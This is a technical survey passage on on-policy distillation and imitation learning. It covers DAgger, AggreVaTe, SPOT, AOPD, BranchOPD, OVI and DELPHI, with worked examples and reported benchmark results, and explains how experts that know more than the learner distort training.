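Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one, the teacher. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023), the student generates the training text. At each position, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The teacher can process the whole text in one pass, without generating any itself.

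Agarwal and colleagues tested this with T5 models. Averaged over student sizes, the students improved 2.1 times as much on summarisation as they did with earlier distillation methods, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives each token a that the student writes in state s the penalty

log π(a|s) − log π_T(a|s),

where π is the student and π_T the teacher. Averaged over the student's choices, this is the reverse KL divergence. The penalty affects only the token itself, not the tokens that led up to it. Thinking Machines Lab also tried counting later penalties and found no benefit.

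With this method, a student with 8 billion parameters improved from 60 to 70 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, in about 150 training steps. Thinking Machines Lab extrapolates that continuing to clone teacher-written solutions would take 9 to 30 times as much computation to make the same gain. It also quotes results from the Qwen3 developers, whose student reached 74.4 per cent with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation and 67.6 per cent with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning.

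Both works cite DAgger as a model for the method. As in DAgger, the student's own text determines the training states, and the teacher provides the probabilities it would assign to each next token there. These probabilities are more informative than a single label, but they describe the teacher's choice and not the consequences of the alternatives. AggreVaTe would estimate those consequences by trying a token, letting the teacher finish the text and scoring the result.

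Suppose the student writes "thus" where the teacher would write "so", and later writes a 7 where the correct digit is 8. If the student gives each token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives each 0.01, both tokens get the same penalty of log 50, or about 3.9, even though "thus" is harmless and the wrong digit may make the answer wrong.

In another example, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalises the tokens where the reasoning goes wrong but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the text before it. This resembles the cliff road, where the expert becomes easy to imitate once the car goes over the edge. Later penalties don't count towards earlier tokens, so the student at least isn't rewarded for steering towards states where agreement is easy.

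A teacher's probabilities could in principle contain the missing information. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) derives the ideal teacher from Bayes' rule. It is the student's own policy, restricted to the runs that succeed:

π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) × Q^π(s,a)/V^π(s).

Here Q^π and V^π are the student's chances of success, not costs. If the student picks a token with probability 0.2, and that token raises the student's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6, the ideal teacher picks it with probability 0.4. Distillation from this teacher favours exactly the tokens that help the student succeed. *OPPO* (2026) approximates the ideal teacher with one that can see the correct answer, but *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* reports that such a teacher falls short when the answers are terse. OVI, the value-based method of Viano and colleagues, also applies to chain-of-thought learning.

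### Adding outcomes to distillation

A token preferred by a better teacher model may not help the student. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When to Follow the Teacher*, using 512 solutions by a student with 1.7 billion parameters. They replaced one token with the teacher's top choice and let the student finish. At the position where the two models disagreed most, the swap corrected a wrong answer in 9.6 per cent of cases and made a right answer wrong in 9.8 per cent. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since any change partway through a long solution can alter the final answer.

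Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPOT*, measure the consequences directly. At a few positions in the student's text, they try the teacher's most likely tokens, let the student finish each version and check the answers. The target probability of each token is then proportional to

π_T(a|s) × exp(γV̂(a)),

where V̂(a) is the share of correct answers and γ sets how much the outcomes count. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but the student succeeds 20 per cent of the time after the more likely one and 80 per cent of the time after the other. With γ = 2, the targets are 0.41 and 0.59.

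The update is again exponentiated, but it starts from the teacher's probabilities and uses the student's success. In LOLS terms, the learner performs both the roll-in and the roll-out. The teacher mainly reduces a huge vocabulary to a few tokens worth testing.

Qu and colleagues tested SPOT on six maths benchmarks, using student models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Compared with plain on-policy distillation, SPOT raised average accuracy by 0.47 to 1.48 points and the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 4.55 to 5.28 points. The method therefore widened the range of problems the student could sometimes solve more than it improved the reliability of each attempt.

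Sabbaghi and colleagues avoid the extra roll-outs with AOPD, which weights each of the teacher's tokens by its advantage for the student and estimates that advantage from the student's complete solutions. If a solution does better than the student's other attempts at the problem, AOPD reinforces its tokens, especially those the teacher also favours, and discourages the teacher's alternatives. If the solution does worse, AOPD does the opposite. To estimate the advantage, AOPD multiplies outcomes by the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, capped at 4 to limit noise.

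At the fork in the two-roads example, a student that takes each road half the time has an average cost of 26. Its cost on the narrow road is 37, so that road's advantage is 11. Plain distillation moves the student towards the narrow road because the expert prefers it, while AOPD moves the student away from it. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that a small enough AOPD step never lowers the student's expected reward. The proof assumes exact advantages and a policy that can change separately in every state, so it doesn't cover training a real network. They also show that adding a reward for correct answers to plain distillation may not prevent harmful steps.

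The table gives scores in per cent for the 1.7-billion-parameter student, with larger models as teachers.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC (maths) | HMMT (maths) | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 40.1 | 5.8 | 68.3 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 22.3 | 51.4 | 10.6 | 71.8 |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 32.1 | 61.8 | 16.0 | 71.3 |
| GRPO plus distillation (KDRL) | 25.0 | 55.8 | 12.1 | 71.5 |
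| AOPD | 35.0 | 65.1 | 15.8 | 74.4 |

AOPD beat plain distillation on three of these four tests, but plain distillation was slightly better on HMMT and on a coding test in several programming languages.

Other methods from 2026 use roll-outs without measuring the task's outcome. *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) lets the teacher continue the student's text for several tokens. The teacher's predictions become more certain as it writes, but each extra token moves the training states further from those the student will reach, so the method limits the length. In *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026), the teacher replaces one of the student's turns in a longer task. The method keeps the replacement only if it increases the share of tokens the teacher prefers in the student's next few turns. This share measures agreement with the teacher, which can be high even after a fatal mistake.

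*Branching On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BranchOPD, in which the student writes several new continuations from positions where it is uncertain or disagrees with the teacher. The teacher scores every token. This provides more training states but no costs-to-go. A separate correction teaches the student to stop after its final answer. The table shows average accuracy on three maths tests for a student with 4 billion parameters.

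| Training | Without the stopping correction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation, one solution per problem | 25.82 | 38.94 |
| On-policy distillation, seven solutions per problem | 27.84 | 39.09 |
| SPOT | 38.43 | not reported |
| BranchOPD | not reported | 44.37 |

BranchOPD gains 18.55 points over plain distillation, with 13.12 coming from the stopping correction alone and 5.43 from branching. Writing seven separate solutions adds almost nothing, so the choice of where to branch seems to matter more than the amount of text. Chen and colleagues also report that BranchOPD beats SPOT by 5.94 points, but SPOT ran without the stopping correction, so the comparison can't show whether extra states are more useful than measured outcomes.

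## Experts that see or can do more than the learner

An expert used in training often has information or skill that the learner will lack. A planner may work from the complete map of a building that the learner has to explore, and a large network may follow rules that a small one can't represent. The expert's cost-to-go then depends on these advantages, as in the two-roads example.

### Costs that assume the map is known

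Suppose a robot has to leave a building through one of two doors. The good door has no cost, and the other leads to a detour with a cost of 10. Each door is equally likely to be the good one. The robot can walk straight to the doors, or it can first look through a window, at a cost of 1, to see which door is good. The expert has the floor plan, so it always picks the good door.

| First action | Expert's cost-to-go if the left door is good | If the right door is good | Average | Lowest cost the learner can expect |
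|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the doors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Look first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The start looks the same to the learner in both cases, so the best it can do with these costs is to average them. Walking has the lower average cost, so AggreVaTe learns to pass the window and then guess, however much data it gets. The expert gains nothing from looking, so its cost-to-go includes the cost of looking without the benefit to the learner. Action labels don't teach the learner to look either, because the expert never does.

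Even when averaging favours looking, it can do so for the wrong reason. If the window were next to the doors, the average costs there would be 5 for each door and 1 for looking, because they are calculated as if the robot had the floor plan from the next step on. A pause that cost 0.5 and revealed nothing would have an average of 0.5, so averaging would favour it over looking.

Mixed roll-outs, as in LOLS, can correct the error if the learner can use what it observes. Suppose it picks the wrong door with probability q after looking. With β = 0.5, the training cost is 2.5 for walking and 1 + 5q for looking, so looking has the lower cost if q is below 0.3. However, a learner that never looks gets no training in how to use the view, and its q may stay at 0.5.

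### Exploring with a clairvoyant planner

Choudhury, Kapoor and colleagues, in *Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning*, trained robots to map unknown surroundings. The robot moves between sensing locations to cover as much of the surfaces of nearby objects as it can, sometimes within a travel budget. The expert is a "clairvoyant oracle", a planner that has the complete map.

When the robot has a travel budget, training follows AggreVaTe on randomly drawn maps, and the planner finishes each run. A random forest (a collection of decision trees) learns to use what the robot has seen so far to predict the remaining gain in coverage.

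The learner's best prediction of the planner's values from partial information is their average over all the maps that fit the information, weighted by how likely each map is. The learner therefore imitates what Choudhury and colleagues call a hallucinating oracle, an imaginary expert that calculates these probabilities, averages the planner's values and takes the action with the best average. The learner gets the same result without calculating the probabilities. It also inherits the flaw in the averages. Because the planner has the full map, its values give no credit for learning more about the map, so neither the oracle nor the learner would take an action just to gather information.

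For tasks without a travel budget, the learner predicts only the immediate gain in coverage. Its policy is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible policy's expected coverage, minus terms for prediction errors and limited training. The proof relies on adaptive submodularity, a form of diminishing returns which means that the expected gain from visiting a location never increases as the robot learns more. Coverage has this property, but the two-door example lacks it because a look through the window can raise the expected saving from choosing the left door from 5 to 10.

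With a travel budget, the guarantee only compares the learner with the hallucinating oracle, and no theorem says how good that oracle is.

The experiments compared the learned policies with hand-written rules that estimate how informative each location is. On two-dimensional maps of parallel lines, a rule that favors the hidden backs of objects beat one that favors the most uncertain areas. On maps with blocks scattered around the edge, the uncertainty rule eventually overtook the other. The learned policy beat both rules on both kinds of map, after training on 100 maps of each kind. Another policy, trained on simulated offices, circled the desk in a recording of a real office.

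In a wider set of tests, with only 10 maps per dataset, the learned policies did best on most datasets but did worse than the uncertainty rule on randomly scattered forests, where there was little pattern to learn.

### How much the expert should know

When the expert is a program, its designers can choose how much information it gets. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) tested this choice on a simulated clinic. About 100 patients call in turn, and the program assigns each one to one of four physicians or rejects the request. The penalty is 200 for rejecting an urgent patient and 50 for rejecting a routine one. Urgent patients tend to call late, so the program has to keep places free for them.

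The learners trained on the expert's actions, not on its costs-to-go. The table shows the average cost of the learned policies on 1,000 test days. Each learner trained on 4,000 simulated days, either in one batch or in 400 rounds of DAgger.

| What the expert plans for | One batch | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| The actual future calls | 2,137 | 1,957 |
| One predicted future | 1,962 | 1,943 |
| 5 sampled futures | 1,758 | 1,748 |
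| 30 sampled futures | 1,679 | 1,674 |

The expert that knew the future calls had by far the lowest cost, 1,299, but its learners had the highest. Because the expert knew who would call, it could fill the clinic exactly, and the learner could not. The expert with 30 sampled futures had a cost of 1,647, and its learners came within 2 per cent of that.

DAgger reduced the cost by about 8 per cent with the all-knowing expert and by less than 1 per cent with the others. Gawas and colleagues explain that the all-knowing expert's decisions lead through a narrow range of states, whereas with DAgger it has to plan again from the states that the learner's mistakes lead to. Some of the smaller gains may come from selection, because DAgger produced 400 policies and the researchers kept the one that did best on validation data.

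Limiting what the expert knew worked better than asking it more often. Training in one batch with five sampled futures took 3.8 hours and gave a cost of 1,758, while DAgger with the all-knowing expert took 13.5 hours and gave 1,957.

However, experts with sampled futures do not solve the problem in general. They plan as if they will know the future after the current decision, so they would also walk past the window. This does little harm in the clinic, where no decision reveals who will call next.

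### Representing the policy or its values

A learner can see everything the expert sees and still be unable to copy it, because the learner's policy class Π may not contain the expert's policy. Policy realizability is the condition that Π does contain it. Value realizability is the condition that a class F of candidate cost-to-go functions contains Q^e. Value realizability can be much easier to meet, because a value function can leave out choices that don't affect the cost.

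Suppose a road has 20 obstacles, and the expert passes each one on the left or the right according to some arbitrary habit. There are 2^20, or about a million, such experts, but they all have the same Q^e, in which passing on either side costs 0 and driving into the obstacle costs 50. The habit might also depend on irrelevant detail, such as the pattern of leaves on the road. The learner would then have to recognise the pattern to copy the policy, but only the obstacle to represent Q^e. Viano and colleagues construct a family of tasks with such irrelevant detail in which any policy class that covers all the experts must be exponentially large, while a two-dimensional value class is enough.

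Neither condition implies the other in general. But if the expert is optimal, any policy class that contains it can be turned into a value class of at most the same size. Each policy becomes a function that assigns 0 to the actions the policy might take and the highest possible cost to all others. The expert's function may differ from Q^e, but it is good enough for the algorithm described next.

### OVI: learning values from actions alone

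OVI replaces the unknown Q^e in the performance difference lemma with the worst case over F. Because F contains Q^e, this gives an upper bound:

J(π) − J(e) ≤ Σ_t max_{Q∈F} E[Q(s_t, π) − Q(s_t, e)].

Here Q(s, π) is the average of Q over the actions that π might take in s. To make the bound small, OVI learns a separate policy for each step t, in order:

1. Run the policies already learned for steps 1 to t − 1, and ask the expert for its action a_i in each state s_i that they reach.
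2. Start with a policy π_1 that picks every action with equal probability.
3. In round k, find the candidate Q_k in F that makes the current policy look worst compared with the expert, by maximising Σ_i [Q(s_i, π_k) − Q(s_i, a_i)].
4. Update the policy: π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp(−ηQ_k(s,a)).
5. After K rounds, use the average of the K policies at step t.

This is the exponentiated update from AggreVaTeD, with an adversary's guess in place of the expert's true costs. The algorithm trains one step at a time because the states at step t depend only on the earlier policies, which are already fixed. If all the steps trained together, updating one policy would also change the states at later steps.

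For example, suppose F contains two candidates for the costs at an obstacle. Candidate A assigns a cost of 0 to passing on either side and 50 to going straight on, and candidate B does the reverse. The expert passes half the obstacles on each side. A policy that picks all three actions equally often costs 16.7 more than the expert under A and 16.7 less under B, so the adversary picks A. With η = 0.1, one update reduces the probability of going straight on from a third to 0.003 and leaves the two sides equally likely, so the learner never has to work out which side the expert prefers.

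AggreVaTe would receive the costs 0, 0 and 50. OVI never learns which candidate is correct, so it has to guard against all of them. But it needs neither a measurable cost nor an expert that finishes runs.

To come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, OVI needs a number of expert queries of order

T⁵Q_max⁴ log(|A|) log(|F|/δ)/ε⁴,

ignoring logarithmic factors, where |A| is the number of actions. The size of the policy class does not appear. The other factors are very large, however. For 10 steps, a total cost of at most 1, four actions, a million candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 25 billion queries. If a class of a million policies contained a deterministic expert, cloning would need about 184 recorded runs. A variant that reuses the expert's answers reduces the queries to about 1.8 million, but the learner still has to make billions of runs of its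 own.

### Why recorded runs are not enough

Viano and colleagues use a two-step task to show why value realizability is not enough without interaction. At the start, actions a and b are equally good, and the expert always takes a. Action b leads to a state where one of two actions has cost 1 and the other has cost 0. F contains two candidates that differ only in which of these two actions has cost 1.

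Recorded runs never reach that state, so they can't show which candidate is correct. A learner that chooses according to the values has no reason to prefer a to b. It takes b half the time and then guesses, for an expected cost of ½ × ½ = ¼, however many runs it has. A single query in the unvisited state would reveal which candidate is correct.

Here the learner could avoid the problem by copying the expert's first action. But if there are many starting states and no pattern in which of the tied actions the expert takes, the learner would have to see nearly every starting state. The general theorem is that every method limited to recorded runs needs on the order of X/ε runs in some two-step tasks with about X states, even when F has only two members. Recorded runs are enough if the expert visits a wide enough range of states, but the researchers do not consider this condition easy to satisfy.

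Knowing the cost of each individual step is not enough either, even with interaction. The learner can tell from these costs which states are good but not which actions lead to them, and in some two-step tasks it again needs on the order of X/ε rounds.

| What the learner can represent | Recorded runs | Expert's actions on request |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's policy | Enough (cloning) | Enough (DAgger) |
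| Only the expert's cost-to-go | Not enough in general | Enough (OVI) |
| Only the cost of each step | Not enough in general | Not enough in general |

### Tests with small networks

The experiments with shrinking networks, in which OVI outperformed cloning and DAgger, used four simulated control tasks and an expert network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. The learner networks also had two hidden layers, with widths of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 units. Methods that use recorded data got 10 expert runs, interactive methods got 10 rounds of labels, and each result is an average over 50 random seeds.

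At width 64, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks. OVI did best at every width and still did well at width 2. SPOIL, which learns values from recorded runs, generally got worse faster than OVI as width shrank, especially at balancing a pole and swinging up a two-link pendulum. Both interaction and value learning therefore seem to matter.

The theorem does not cover the version of OVI used in these tests, which had one policy for all steps. The theorem's version combines many value functions, so a small value network does not by itself give a small final policy.

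In a separate artificial task with many tied actions, OVI's cost approached the expert's much faster than DAgger's did. DAgger's runs gradually became more like the expert's, but OVI's stayed just as different, so OVI had learned to do as well as the expert in a different way.

### How few queries can be enough

If the learner can also observe costs and return to the state it has just left, it may need very few answers from the expert. Amortila, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets*, assume that V^e(s) is a weighted sum of d known features of the state. Only the weights are unknown. Their algorithm, DELPHI, works by guessing and checking:

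1. Among all the weights that fit the expert's answers so far, pick those that predict the lowest cost from the start.
2. In each state, look for an action for which the prediction adds up: the predicted cost-to-go should equal the cost of the action plus the average prediction for the next state. Take that action.
3. If no action passes this test, ask the expert what it would do, measure the result, and go back to step 1.
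4. If many runs finish without a failure, stop.

Each answer adds a linear equation that the true weights satisfy and the current guess does not. With d unknown weights, there can be only about d such equations. When the failures stop, the predicted cost is close to the real cost of the learner's policy. Since the guess was optimistic, the real cost is at most slightly higher than the expert's.

Allowing for measurement errors, DELPHI needs on the order of d log(B/ε) queries regardless of the task's length, where B limits the size of the weights. Ignoring constants, that is about 23 queries for d = 10, B = 1 and ε = 0.1. Amortila and colleagues put the requirement for AggreVaTe at roughly dT⁴/ε², or 10 million queries for T = 10 steps, again ignoring constants. DELPHI compensates for its fewer queries by exploring on its own, which takes on the order of d²T⁵|A|B⁴/ε⁴ steps, or 400 billion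 in this example with four actions.

Without any expert, some tasks of this kind require exponentially many steps. With an expert, any learner with a polynomial exploration budget provably needs roughly √d queries in the worst case. If the expert's policy, rather than its value function, is linear in the features, the minimum is about d queries.

DELPHI queries the expert for actions, so even here the learner doesn't need a cost-to-go oracle. But an oracle that returned exact values of V^e would make the weights trivial to find, because d values from sufficiently different states determine them.

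### Cloning an expert outside the class

Cloning with the log loss has no horizon penalty of its own when Π contains the expert. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study the case where Π doesn't contain the expert. They measure misfit by the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's runs and the expert's, and ask how many times larger the learner's misfit can be than that of the best policy in Π.

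For log-loss cloning, the factor can grow in proportion to T. Suppose a task has 100 steps and Π contains two policies. The first copies the expert except in the 1 per cent of runs that take place in fog, where it gives each of the expert's actions a probability of 0.1. The second copies the expert except at one fork, where the expert always turns left and the policy turns left or right with equal probability.

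The first policy's average log loss per run is 0.01 × 100 × log 10, or about 2.3. The second policy's is log 2, or about 0.69, so cloning picks the second. That policy departs from the expert in half of all runs, while the first departs in only 1 per cent. With 10 steps instead of 100, the first policy's loss would be 0.23, and cloning would pick it.

If a policy gives zero probability to an action the expert takes, its log loss is infinite and the factor is unbounded. When the expert is a model whose action probabilities are available, as in distillation, Rohatgi and colleagues fix this by mixing a little of the expert's probability into the learner's during training. The factor then grows roughly in proportion to T.

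Another estimator keeps the factor constant regardless of task length, but it compares the probabilities of complete runs under every pair of policies, which is impractical for large policy classes. In general, no method that adds up a separate loss for each step can keep the factor constant. The proof of this also covers some interactive methods, such as one that trains a separate policy for each step in order. However, the best policy's misfit in that proof is only 2^(−T), so the absolute errors may be tiny.

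Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a constant factor either, even for policies that score actions by a weighted sum of fixed features. With only two actions, extra computation can reduce the factor to about T/K for any constant K.

These results concern matching the expert's runs. This is the natural aim when the costs are unknown, because any difference between the learner's runs and the expert's might add a large cost. A learner with access to Q^e can ignore differences that add no cost.

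### What the oracle adds when nothing is realizable

The combination-lock task from *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* shows the limit of this advantage. Finding the right policy there takes about as many oracle queries as there are policies in Π, and a learner with a simulator could try them all without the oracle. In the worst case, exact values of Q^e therefore barely help such a learner. Value realizability would not help either, because the rule for success in the roughly 2^T final states is arbitrary. A class F that covered every possible rule would have about 2^(2^T) members, so log |F| would be exponential in T.

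*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* notes that the lower bound extends to experts that only name actions, because a learner with the Q^e oracle can find a best action by querying each one. This is true if the expert's tie-breaking reveals nothing. But if the expert follows the successful sequence, T action labels or one recorded run reveal the whole sequence, while the oracle's values are still tied at every turn except the last.

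Π doesn't contain this expert, because the expert also knows what to do in the final states. But the expert never reaches those states when it follows the sequence, so its runs are identical to those of a policy in Π. The misfit is zero by Rohatgi and colleagues' measure, and cloning succeeds, while a learner that relies on Q^e alone would have to search.
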